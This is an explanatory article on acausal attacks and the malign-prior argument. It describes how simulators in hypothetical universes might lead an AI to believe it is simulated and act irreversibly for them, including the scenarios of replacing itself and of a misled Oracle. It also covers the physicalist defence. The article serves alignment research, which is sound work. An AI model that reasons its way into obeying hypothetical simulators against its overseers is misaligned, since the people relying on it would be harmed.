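# Acausal attacks: Vanessa Kosoy on simulators who manipulate a learning agent

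## What an acausal attack is

An acausal attack is an attempt to influence an agent without physical contact, by simulating the agent to shape what it believes about its situation. The idea comes from theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The attacker and target may live in different universes, and the attacker's universe may exist only as a possibility that the target considers.

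In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel describe the attack through two imaginary agents. Kappa is a superintelligent AI that people deploy in our universe. Mu is a superintelligent agent in a purely hypothetical universe, and it wants to affect ours. No signal can pass between them, but Mu can simulate Kappa's surroundings, including a Kappa that receives the same observations as the real one. Kappa does not know in advance whether it is the real Kappa or a simulated one. It has to weigh the true hypothesis, which describes its real universe and its place there, against the simulation hypothesis, that its observations come from a simulation run by attackers. Mu sets up the simulation so that the simulation hypothesis is much simpler than the true one. Because Kappa prefers simple hypotheses, it becomes overwhelmingly confident in the simulation hypothesis.

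So far Kappa's predictions all come true, because the simulation tracks our world. The harm comes when Mu chooses a point at which the simulation will depart from our reality. The real Kappa never sees this departure, but because it expects one, it takes an irreversible action that favours Mu. In Appel's *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI*, the attacker relies only on a threat, as the simulation hypothesis predicts doom unless the target does what the attacker wants. Kosoy and Appel compare the attack to a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until behaving badly benefits it. They add that Kappa must be able to work out Mu's motives in some detail, since otherwise it would not know which action Mu wanted.

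### Priors, agents and bridge rules

The simplicity of a hypothesis can be measured by its description complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies it. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. The Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, bases these probabilities on program length. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the prior covers every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that prints a string without taking any input, and a machine with a description n bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. The probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all the machines that print it. To predict what follows 0101, the agent scales the totals for 01010 and 01011 so that they add up to one.

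Each extra bit therefore halves a hypothesis's weight. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and one a hundred bits longer starts with less than 10⁻³⁰ of it. Evidence eliminates programs that predict wrongly, but two programs that have predicted everything correctly keep their original ratio of weights. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a very short program can spend aeons computing a vast universe and still carry great weight. A hypothesis's length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, and it serves as a theoretical ideal.

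The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, which turns this ideal into an agent. AIXI works out how much reward a plan would earn in each computable environment. It weights each result by how simple the environment is and how well it fits the observations so far, then picks the plan with the highest total. Like the prior, AIXI is uncomputable, but Kosoy and Appel treat it as the most specific version of the field's standard model of an ideal agent.

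AIXI is also a cartesian agent: it states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own actions and observations, with a fixed boundary between itself and the world. In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy argues that such an agent can't use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. The equations of physics describe quantum fields and particles, not what an eye will see when the head turns two degrees to the right. The hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which translates the physical state of the world into the agent's observations and the agent's actions into physical events. For a robot, the bridge rule has to locate the robot's camera in the universe, convert the state of the quantum fields there into pixel values, and convert the robot's signals to its arms into physical events. Kosoy calls this translation "monstrous" compared with the simple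 equations of physics. She and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

In a second example from Kosoy and Appel, somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. This is a complicated event to a physicist, since it involves one device and one piece of cloth, but to a cartesian agent "all pixels black" is about as short as a description can be. A hypothesis on which the constants of nature change whenever the pixels go black is therefore only a few bits longer than ordinary physics, and the agent cannot dismiss it. Kosoy and Appel conclude that cartesian reasoning is biased in the observer's favour. Mu exploits this bias by centring the simulation on Kappa's point of view. The observer really does have a special place in that simulation, so the bridge rule can be short.

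### How a hypothetical agent gains influence

Mu can influence the Solomonoff prior even if Mu does not exist, because what a program prints is a mathematical fact, whether or not any machine ever runs the program. Suppose that a short program simulates a universe containing Mu and prints what happens at one spot there. Mu's behaviour at that spot then determines the program's output, which counts towards the prior.

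Xu illustrates this with humans as the attackers. Imagine a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 on, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. By moving iron, people could change what the program prints, which would affect the predictions of anyone in any universe who uses the prior. The effect would be very small, because the program is long and so has little weight in the prior. A serious attacker would look for places in its own universe that a much shorter program could read, and write its messages there.

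AIXI, in effect, runs every program, so it finds Mu's messages by brute calculation. A real machine cannot do this, but it might still reach the same conclusion. After the physicalism paper, Kosoy wrote a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that uses a fable to explain why. You wake without memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards tell you that they have summoned you, the Holy One, to save their world. You are far cleverer than they are and soon master the laws of that world, but the laws do not explain why you are the Holy One rather than a milkmaid in a nearby village. So you take up what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life would want to simulate. You find that many simple universes contain civilisations with a motive to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. That would explain why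 you are who you are. You conclude that the simulators are your real summoners, estimate what they want, and start providing it.

All influence from outside the wizards' world comes through the Holy One's own reasoning, since nobody out there has sent the Holy One anything. That reasoning can be rough. Kosoy grants that no mind could predict a particular distant universe in much detail, and supposes only that a mind could estimate some statistics of the whole range of them. Mu's motive and Kappa's expectation also depend on each other. Simulating Kappa benefits Mu only because Kappa, after thinking the matter through, will expect to be in a simulation, and that expectation is reasonable only because Mu has this motive. An agent too limited to think about Mu would be safe from it, but Kosoy considers it very dangerous to rely on this, because the protection disappears as the agent becomes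 more capable.

One can object to the word "attack". If the best available reasoning implies that Kappa is probably in a simulation, then perhaps Kappa ought to believe it, and nobody has tricked it. Cole Wyeth started from roughly this view and moved some way from it after discussions with Kosoy and others, as he recounts in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The objection depends largely on whether a short bridge rule is good evidence that Kappa is in a simulation. If it is, Kappa is merely unlucky to be one of the real copies. Kosoy holds that a world does not become more probable because one observer's camera is easy to locate in it, and that an agent that reasons otherwise has a flaw others can exploit.

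### From Christiano's argument to Kosoy's

Nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) traces the debate to a 2016 blog post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the original argument. Christiano claimed that the Solomonoff prior, which he called the universal prior, is "malign", meaning that much of its weight may lie with programs whose output intelligent beings control for their own purposes. A simple set of physical laws, run for long enough, will probably produce life somewhere. Some of that life will understand its own physics, realise that a short program generates its universe, and work out the locations from which such a program would most simply read its output. It can then use those locations to output accurate predictions about some other world, gain the trust of whoever is using the prior there, and distort the predictions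 when an important decision depends on them.

Christiano later retold this from the attackers' side, in a discussion under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. The attackers sample civilisations at random and pick out the inputs to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff's method. They then rank the inputs by how much prior weight the target's version of the method gives to the attackers' universe, and by how much they would gain by corrupting the answer.

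Kosoy responded in an early forum comment, in which Mu is already the attacker. She thought the problem was worse than Christiano did. Any realistic AI lives in a world too complex for it to emulate, so it must reason abstractly about what is likely, and abstract reasoning can arrive at Mu without explicitly using the Solomonoff prior. She also considered whether Kappa could avoid the attack by acting as though it were the real Kappa, whatever the odds, because the real one can affect far more than its simulated copies can. This works only if Kappa already knows what it values. An AI that has to learn human values by watching people would be open to attack while learning them, because Mu could lead it to believe that the creatures it watches are "mumans", which look human but have Mu's values.

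*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post from no later than mid-2017, extended the worry beyond the Solomonoff prior. In its scenario, aliens guess the sensor readings that humans will one day feed to a predictor. The aliens then build many predictors and feed them the same readings, followed by a message they choose. If they guess well, most of the predictors that ever see those readings belong to aliens, and a predictor that tries to infer which of them it is will expect the message. The aliens do not need simulations, since they could stock real planets as "zoos" that resemble Earth. A commenter under the post repeated the point about learning values from a human teacher and called the whole problem "this acausal attack".

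In a 2020 post, Xu gathered the argument and the main objections to it, claiming almost no originality. Xu attributes part of the problem to the Solomonoff prior itself and its "unintuitive notion of 'simplicity'", and suggests that the attack might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy argues in her review that the attack needs a bias towards simple explanations, hypotheses in cartesian form, and enough reasoning power for metacosmology. In her view, any powerful agent will have the bias and a sufficiently powerful one will have the reasoning power, so she instead blames the cartesian form and the bridge rules that come with it. Appel, her co-author on the framework meant to do without them, mentions in his summary that he did not at first regard the attack as a problem or agree with her that it works through bridge rules.

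### Trade, hacking and misaligned subagents

Acausal trade, or acausal bargaining, also involves agents that cannot communicate. Kosoy gives Filan the example of two agents in separate universes. One likes apples and lives where bananas grow well, while the other likes bananas and lives where apples grow well. Each can reason about the other, and if each cares about fruit in both universes, both gain when each grows what the other likes. This bargain depends on both agents having an accurate picture of who and where they are, whereas Mu's attack depends on Kappa having a false one. Mu may well promise Kappa rewards or threaten it with punishments, but these exist only inside the simulation, and the real Kappa irreversibly gives something up for a reward it can never receive. Some cases can still fall between trade and attack. *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that even trade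 with distant aliens can go badly for an agent that does not yet know which resources it values.

Hacking is causal, because an intruder sends a signal or a program interferes with the machine that runs it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* mentions models that might learn "row-hammer" attacks, which access computer memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip. It reports that Kosoy calls such things "non-Cartesian daemons" because they break the system's rules for input and output. In an acausal attack, by contrast, every component works as its designers specified. Disconnecting the computer from all networks would not help, because nothing comes in from outside.

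A misaligned subagent is harder to distinguish from an acausal attack. Training an AI system means searching for a program that performs well, and the search may find one with its own goals, which performs well in training but pursues something unwanted afterwards. Kosoy calls this a "Cartesian daemon" because it keeps to the intended inputs and outputs. Such a subagent is physically present in the trained system, where engineers might find it or train it away. Mu is part of what a hypothesis describes, and a system with no hidden goals could still reason its way to Mu. The distinction is least clear for an agent like AIXI, which runs its hypotheses in full and so, in a sense, has the attackers inside its own calculations. Another review of Xu's post therefore describes the malign-prior argument as a foundational model for thinking about hidden agents inside learning systems generally.

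## How a simulation can look likelier than the real world

The argument that an acausal attack would work rests on six premises:

1. The target favours simple hypotheses and states them in terms of its own observations.
2. Some simple universe contains intelligent beings who want to influence the target and can work out what it will observe.
3. The attackers' universe, plus a place in it where they write their predictions, takes fewer bits to describe than the target's universe plus its bridge rule.
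4. The attackers predict the target's observations correctly until a decision that matters to them.
5. One false belief at that moment is enough to give them what they want.
6. The target can find the simulation hypothesis, either by running every program or by reasoning about what simulators would do.

AIXI satisfies the first premise by definition. Appel's summary of the problem is mostly about the third, the comparison of lengths.

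### Comparing the two descriptions

In Appel's account, the attackers choose two spots in their universe that are easy to describe: an input, where a program could feed in data from the target's world, and an output channel, where they write predictions of what the target will see next. They then control a program that runs their universe, supplies the input and reads the output. This program competes with one that runs the target's own universe and applies the bridge rule.

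An invented example shows how the lengths compare:

| | True hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 1,000 bits | 995 bits |
| Finding the observations in it | 300 bits (bridge rule) | 205 bits (output channel) |
| Total | 1,300 bits | 1,200 bits |

The simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the real-world hypothesis, so it has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight until one of them makes a wrong prediction. Kosoy uses a gap of this size in her interview with Filan, also purely as an illustration.

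Only 5 bits of the attackers' 100-bit lead come from the laws. Even if their universe had more complicated laws than ours, say 1,050 bits, they would still lead by 45 bits, a factor of about 35 trillion. But if the bridge rule took 100 bits instead of 300, with the original laws, the true hypothesis would lead by 100 bits, and the attackers would have a negligible effect on the target's probabilities.

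Appel argues that a universe containing a simulation of our world can still be simpler than our world, because description complexity measures the length of the program that generates a universe, and a short program can produce an enormously intricate one. The attackers still have to locate the target's camera and work out what it shows, which is the job of the bridge rule. They do this while the program runs, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

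If this trick works for attackers, it might also work for an honest predictor. A short program could contain an agent that wants only to predict the target's observations accurately, and that agent would work out the bridge rule too. Appel thinks such a program would probably be longer than the attackers' program. Simple physical laws may produce agents with a motive to attack without further instructions, whereas the honest predictor's program has to specify the goal of accurately predicting one particular universe. This is plausible, but he gives no calculation.

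The attackers' eventual betrayal adds no bits to the program either. An explicit instruction to "predict correctly a million times, then lie" would make the program longer, but as Xu points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the program doesn't need one. The attackers decide to lie by themselves, as a result of the laws that produced them.

Xu also estimates how short the attackers' description could be. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and when. The total is about 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. People have found patterns of ten cells that grow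 forever, but nobody has shown that any pattern small enough to fit in 8 bytes leads to intelligence. Xu also doesn't estimate the length of the true hypothesis, so his estimate can't show which of the two is shorter.

The attackers also have to control the spot the program reads. The simplest program might read a cell from the first moment of the universe, long before anyone exists to change it. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the true hypothesis has the same difficulty, since it too must start reading at some particular late time. Some very large numbers also have very short descriptions, so a late start need not take many bits to specify.

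The choice of programming language matters more. It can easily change a description's length by more than 100 bits, so a different language could erase or reverse the attackers' lead. Xu expects attackers to look for targets whose language happens to describe the attackers' universe briefly.

### Few simple universes, many possible targets

Each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many 1,300-bit programs as 1,200-bit ones. If each attacking program could deceive only one target, almost every target would be safe. Appel raises this objection himself, observing that attackers can only "punch down" at universes more complex than their own. Attackers gain little by using several output channels at once, because a universe has few locations with very short descriptions.

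He gives two answers. The first is that universes with a powerful AI are unusual because whoever controls the AI controls much of the future, so they should attract far more attention from attackers than a typical complex universe. The second is that the attackers need a description shorter than the laws and the bridge rule combined, and that total can be large even where the laws are simple. A commenter on his summary objected that an agent with simple laws and a long bridge rule is a complex agent, and that complex agents still far outnumber the short programs that could deceive them. This seems right as a reply to the second answer, because the count of complex agents already includes bridge rules. It doesn't refute the first, which claims only that attackers will concentrate on a few unusual targets.

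Another commenter suggested that attackers don't need to choose a target in advance. They could watch the input, infer which universe it comes from, and adjust their predictions. No computable universe can contain a perfect Solomonoff predictor, but the commenter thought attackers could still predict a wide range of universes well, such as all those a computer can simulate in a reasonable time.

This flexibility reduces the attackers' lead. Attackers who don't yet know which world they face must spread their predictions over the possibilities, and a hypothesis loses weight whenever it gives a low probability to what actually happens. If the attackers in the invented example spread their predictions evenly over 2⁶⁰ worlds, they lose 60 bits in identifying the right one, and their lead shrinks from 100 bits to 40. With 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, they have no lead left. One program can therefore threaten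 a great many targets, but only a tiny share of all the worlds with 1,300-bit descriptions.

The attackers do better if they ignore worlds that can't benefit them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given group of attackers, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. If both guesses are right, the attackers can concentrate their predictions by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. The true hypothesis doesn't get this advantage, because the laws of physics don't single out the places where someone is about to make an important decision.

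If many groups of attackers want different things, their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest universe among them probably outweighs the rest, since weight falls so quickly with length. Even a hundred equally simple groups could avoid a stalemate if each interfered in any given decision with only a 1% chance. He adds that the argument needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants care about the decision. That is a much weaker requirement, but it still depends on what beings nobody has observed would want.

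### One error may be enough

Solomonoff's method has a guarantee that seems to rule out the attack. Suppose every hypothesis makes definite predictions and the agent always chooses the prediction with the greater total weight behind it. Each error then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the hypotheses the agent followed have failed. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true hypothesis, which is 2⁻¹³⁰⁰ in the example. The agent can therefore make at most 1,300 errors, however long it runs.

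John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, develops this objection in a review of Xu's post. With enough data, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff's in any computable world, so agents who sacrifice accuracy to gain influence eventually lose that influence. Training the predictor on plenty of data before asking it anything important should then be enough, though Wentworth adds that nobody can compute how much data that would take.

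Wentworth also points out that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor is not computable. Someone in such a world could use a copy of the predictor to learn what the original will predict, then make the opposite happen every time. Less hostile worlds also cause problems, because AIXI's future observations depend on its own actions. He concludes that the prior is dangerous only in certain environments, and he expects the problem to disappear once researchers have a good theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

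According to a reply to Wentworth, an attack requires much less. The target only has to face some important decisions on which it gets no feedback in time, and the attackers have to be able to recognise those decisions. The attackers can then predict honestly everywhere else. Wentworth accepts that feedback is central, but he cares less about catastrophes than about whether the trainers can tell which decision is correct and find the relevant cases to train on.

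A limit of 1,300 errors offers little protection if the first one is fatal. Kosoy gives Filan the example of a simulation in which something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible happens if it does not. The real AI replaces itself, and the wonderful thing never happens. This disproves the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new AI is serving the attackers.

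An agent may hold some false predictions that it never tests. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that AIXI learns to predict with few errors "only on policy", meaning for the actions it takes. Filan suggests that attackers could use this by having the simulation hypothesis predict a terrible outcome for any departure from a certain course of action. The target would never depart from it, and so would never find out that the prediction was false. Kosoy agrees that this makes agents that choose actions more vulnerable than pure predictors.

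An AI that only makes forecasts is still vulnerable, because if people act on its forecasts, the attackers can choose one that leads those people to do something irreversible. The error bound protects a predictor whose mistakes do little harm and are quickly discovered, but attackers would have no reason to interfere with those predictions.

### Doing without the Solomonoff prior

Nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that attackers can influence the Solomonoff prior but can't reason about it well enough to use that influence. The prior is uncomputable, so attackers inside a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical method would probably favour programs that run quickly. It would then give little weight to a program that has to run a whole universe until life evolves there and simulates other worlds, so on this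 view the attackers couldn't influence it.

Self-reference is also a problem if the attackers simulate a target that in turn runs the attackers' universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, because it has to simulate irrelevant galaxies too. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the target reads the output channel, that moment is already in the attackers' past, so they can no longer change what they wrote.

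One commenter replied that people often influence a process without simulating it. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess which signals a government will trust without simulating the government. Nostalgebraist answered that small approximations sometimes change the result completely. A theory of air flow that ignores the thin layer of air next to a wing, for example, gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The commenter agreed that the malign-prior argument would fail if its approximations were of this kind, but thought they probably were not. As an example, the commenter described a chess program that plays well with a very crude model of its opponent's deeper thinking. Both sides argued by analogy, and neither had a model that could settle the disagreement.

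Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of programming language. Defenders of the method usually reply that the differences disappear with enough data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they must either give up this convergence or accept that the method is uncomputable and can't guide real agents. A computable substitute may lack the ideal prior's guarantees, so it is hard to infer from theorems about the ideal prior whether a real agent would be vulnerable to the attack.

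Kosoy thinks the Solomonoff prior makes the problem look like a quirk of one strange formula. She states her three conditions without mentioning that prior: a bias towards simplicity, cartesian hypotheses and enough reasoning power for metacosmology. The fable of the Holy One is meant to show these conditions in an extremely intelligent mind that still can't compute other universes in detail. In the story, the simulation hypothesis explains the laws of the wizards' world no better than other theories do, so its only advantage is that it explains why you are the Holy One. Kosoy adds that a milkmaid in the same world would find the theory less convincing, because attackers have little reason to target milkmaids.

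The condition about simplicity is the easiest to accept, since an agent with no bias towards simplicity could not generalise from what it has seen. Kosoy believes this bias exposes even artificial neural networks to the attack, as well as agents with a speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. A commenter under *Some problems with making induction benign* asked why a speed prior would not stop the attack, since an abstract reasoner would apparently still have to simulate the aliens. Kosoy's answer, in a different discussion, is that the target only has to infer what attackers would do, as people work out an opponent's likely move without copying the opponent's brain.

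This makes metacosmology the most speculative of the three conditions. In a discussion under Kosoy's review, a commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this type, given doubts about whether to reason this way at all. Kosoy replied that this was because nobody yet knows metacosmology. She asked the commenter to imagine that it explained the exact values of certain physical constants, and that no other theory could. Such a success would be hard to ignore, but nobody has produced one. It would also be a different kind of evidence from the Holy One's, which concerns only who the observer is.

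David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument about simulators without using description lengths. In his story, humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands. The Oracle has to predict which choice the President will approve of ten years later. Ordinary reasoning suggests that humanity would win the war and be glad it fought. But the Oracle reasons that simulating one Oracle and its observations takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated decisions for every real one of this importance. It estimates that typical simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would show the Oracle a satisfied President if it recommended giving in, so it predicts that the President will approve of that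 choice.

A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. As with the milkmaid, the same evidence supports different conclusions for the farmer and the Oracle because they are in different positions. Matolcsi doesn't think this disagreement is essential, though. Even an Oracle that took for granted that all humans exist could suspect that somebody was simulating the whole Earth, which would still take few resources compared with the universe at stake.

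Because this version counts copies, it avoids most of nostalgebraist's objection. Matolcsi sets aside the worry about computability in a footnote, since the simulators could live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations. But the ratio is far smaller, since a million simulations for each real case amounts to only about 20 bits, compared with 100 in the invented example. Bridge rules also may not be the only source of the problem, because the Oracle's suspicion comes from the number of simulations rather than a saving in description length.

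### Premises that remain informal

Kosoy presents her review as informal and leaves the mathematics for later. The main obstacle to formalizing it is that standard theories of learning assume the truth is among the hypotheses an agent can compute. The target's real universe and the attackers' universe are both too large for the target to compute. Solomonoff's method avoids this difficulty by allowing unlimited computation, but then the predictor can't exist inside any of the worlds it can learn about. The claim that the target will find the simulation hypothesis is therefore precise only for an agent that nobody could build.

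The comparison of description lengths is precisely defined, but nobody has calculated it for our universe and any rival. Wyeth, who later changed his mind, objected under Matolcsi's post that intuition is a poor guide to description complexity and that the original argument was no more rigorous than the Oracle story. Matolcsi agreed that the reasoning could easily be wrong, but thought it too plausible to dismiss. He also expected a superintelligent AI to learn at least a little about what simulators value, and thought this would be enough for the argument to work. Another commenter replied that the AI probably couldn't learn this with any amount of computing power, because civilisations with almost any goal have the same reasons to seek influence.

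In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth now finds the attack more plausible because Solomonoff's method doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. He thinks attackers might exploit this mistake, but he still has many doubts about whether they could. One commenter remained unconvinced and expected the argument to fail once someone tried to formalise it.

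## How physicalism removes the attacker's advantage

Kosoy and Appel object to cartesian agents for several reasons besides the risk of attack. They argue that a towel over the camera can make such an agent doubt the laws of nature, and that the agent can't think about its own origin. People accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they then use it to predict that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. A cartesian agent's hypotheses begin with its first observation, so it takes its own existence for granted instead of trying to explain it.

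Such an agent also starts out knowing very little about what it is. A bridge rule that reads observations from a random clump of dust in space is about as long as one that reads them from a robot's camera, so the agent at first considers them about equally plausible. Solomonoff's method needs fairly little data to correct this, but Kosoy and Appel expect practical learners to do much worse. In their example, an agent earns a reward only by entering the right n-digit password, and the time it needs grows exponentially with n.

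Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to remove the attacker's advantage by describing the world from no particular point of view and letting the agent locate itself within it. The framework builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision.

### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses that each assign definite probabilities. The usual guarantees about its learning fail when the world is too large for any of these hypotheses to describe. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. It has Knightian uncertainty about whatever the set leaves open, meaning it assigns no single probability there. It still has an ordinary prior over many such hypotheses and learns which fit,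 so it doesn't expect disaster everywhere.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents with a betting game. Omega, an excellent predictor, chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has Knightian uncertainty about how Omega chooses. In the worst case she considers, every bet loses money on average, so she refuses to play. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies infra-Bayesianism to agents that learn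 from rewards.

### When a universe runs a program

A physicalist hypothesis, which Kosoy and Appel write as Θ, is an infra-Bayesian belief about physics (Φ) and computation (Γ) jointly. Φ is the set of possible physical states, where a "state" can be a whole history of the universe. Γ is the set of possible "computational universes", each a complete list of what every program outputs. Only one list is correct, but the agent doesn't know which. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the world in quantum fields and another in atoms.

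The joint belief matters because physical events can depend on what programs output. When a computer displays the result of a long calculation, for example, the number on the screen depends on that result. Kosoy uses this dependence to define what it means for a universe to run a program. If the physical world would look completely different depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1, the universe is certainly running the program. If it would look the same either way, there is no reason to think the universe is running it.

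Marcus Ogren applies this test to 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). If nothing in the physical world depends on whether the answer is 16 or 42, then nobody has ever entered the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The agent uses the same test to find itself. Its source code is a program that takes the history of its actions and observations and returns its next action. Kosoy gives Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that its code, given a red room as input, returns "lift the left hand", and then that it returns "lift the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases under the hypothesis, then the universe is running the agent's code with a red room as input, which is what it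 means for the agent to see one. An agent that has seen a red room can then favour the hypotheses that pass this test.

The agent's source code thus replaces the bridge rule. A program can be written to reproduce its own text, so the agent already has its code, and a hypothesis doesn't need extra bits to locate the agent in the universe.

The test does not distinguish between an agent in a robot and the same agent in a simulation. The number of copies doesn't affect the result either, and Kosoy doubts that anyone could count them. Two servers running the agent in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear whether one server that computes every byte twice to catch errors counts as one copy or two.

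If somebody could start the agent's code with false memories, the agent could never trust its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore make the agent responsible only for actions that follow a continuous history, in which the universe has run the agent's code at every earlier step. This excludes a simulation that begins halfway through with false memories, but not one that runs the agent from the beginning, as Mu's could.

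### The bridge transform

The bridge transform works out which programs are running. It uses "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. Θ is a closed convex set of contributions on Γ × Φ, and if it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

The transform adds a third item, α, to each pair of a list y and a physical state x. This α is a set of lists that the physical world does not distinguish from one another. If every list in α gives a program the same output, the universe is running that program. Let E be the set of all triples (y, α, x) in which y belongs to α. The bridge transform Br(Θ) contains exactly those contributions θ on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ that meet two conditions, where 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ:

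1. supp θ ⊆ E
2. for every function s : Γ → Γ, pr(χ · (s × id)∗θ) ∈ Θ

Condition 1 means that θ gives weight only to triples in which the correct list is in α. In condition 2, (s × id)∗ first replaces each list y with another list, s(y), and leaves α and x alone. Then χ, which is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, deletes any triple whose new list lies outside α. Finally, pr drops α, and the original hypothesis must allow what remains. So if the physical world doesn't depend on a program's output, the hypothesis must allow the same physical state with a different output.

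The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and two physical states. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, but it knows how likely each state is for each output:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the part of θ where the program is not running, α contains both outputs. If s changes every output to 0, all of this part's weight moves to output 0, where the hypothesis allows at most 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B. If s changes every output to 1, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8. The weight must satisfy both sets of limits, so it can be at most 0.2 in state A and 0.1 in state B, or 0.3 in total.

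The program is therefore idle with a probability of at most 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, this limit equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is half the sum of the differences between them, which here is (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.7.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would make the transform useless, because more or less every program would count as always running. Suppose the hypothesis gives each output a probability of one half, and the program has no effect on physics. An idle program should then correspond to a distribution with all its weight on the α that contains both outputs. But changing every output to 0 moves the full weight of 1 to output 0, where the hypothesis allows only one half. The distribution therefore fails condition 2, as does any complete distribution that leaves the program idle even part of the time.

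The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour to compare plans. For each plan, it keeps only the part of its beliefs in which its source code follows that plan and finds the worst expected loss there. It then chooses the plan whose worst expected loss is lowest.

### What remains of the attack

Against a physicalist, the attackers have to beat the laws of the target's universe alone, without the bridge rule. Their output channel no longer matters either, because the target looks for places where its code is running, including the attackers' simulation, instead of reading its observations from a particular spot in their universe.

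In the earlier invented example, the true hypothesis loses its 300-bit bridge rule and the simulation hypothesis loses its 205-bit output channel. That leaves the true hypothesis at 1,000 bits and the simulation hypothesis at 995. The simulation hypothesis is still favored, but by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that attacks on a physicalist remain possible but that the simulation hypothesis no longer overwhelmingly outweighs the true one. They think this should allow a defence by "consensus", in which the agent acts only when all its reasonably likely hypotheses agree. Suppose it considers every hypothesis with more than a thousandth of the total weight. At odds of 32 to 1 against it, the true hypothesis has about 3% of the weight and stays on the list. When the simulation hypothesis predicts that something wonderful will follow if the AI replaces itself,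 the true hypothesis predicts otherwise, so the agent doesn't act. At 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, the agent would have dropped the true hypothesis long before, and no hypothesis left on the list would have contradicted the attackers' prediction.

This depends on the two sets of laws having similar lengths. A threshold of one in a thousand tolerates a gap of just under 10 bits. If the attackers' laws took 985 bits instead of 995, they would lead by a factor of 32,768 and the agent would drop the true hypothesis again. Xu's rough estimate for a universe that produces attackers is 14 bytes, or 112 bits, excluding the rule for reading its output. The laws of such a universe would be 888 bits shorter than 1,000-bit laws, even with no advantage from bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel don't estimate the gap between our own laws and those of any attackers. Physicalism removes the advantage attackers get from the target's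 point of view, but not any advantage they get from living in a simpler universe.

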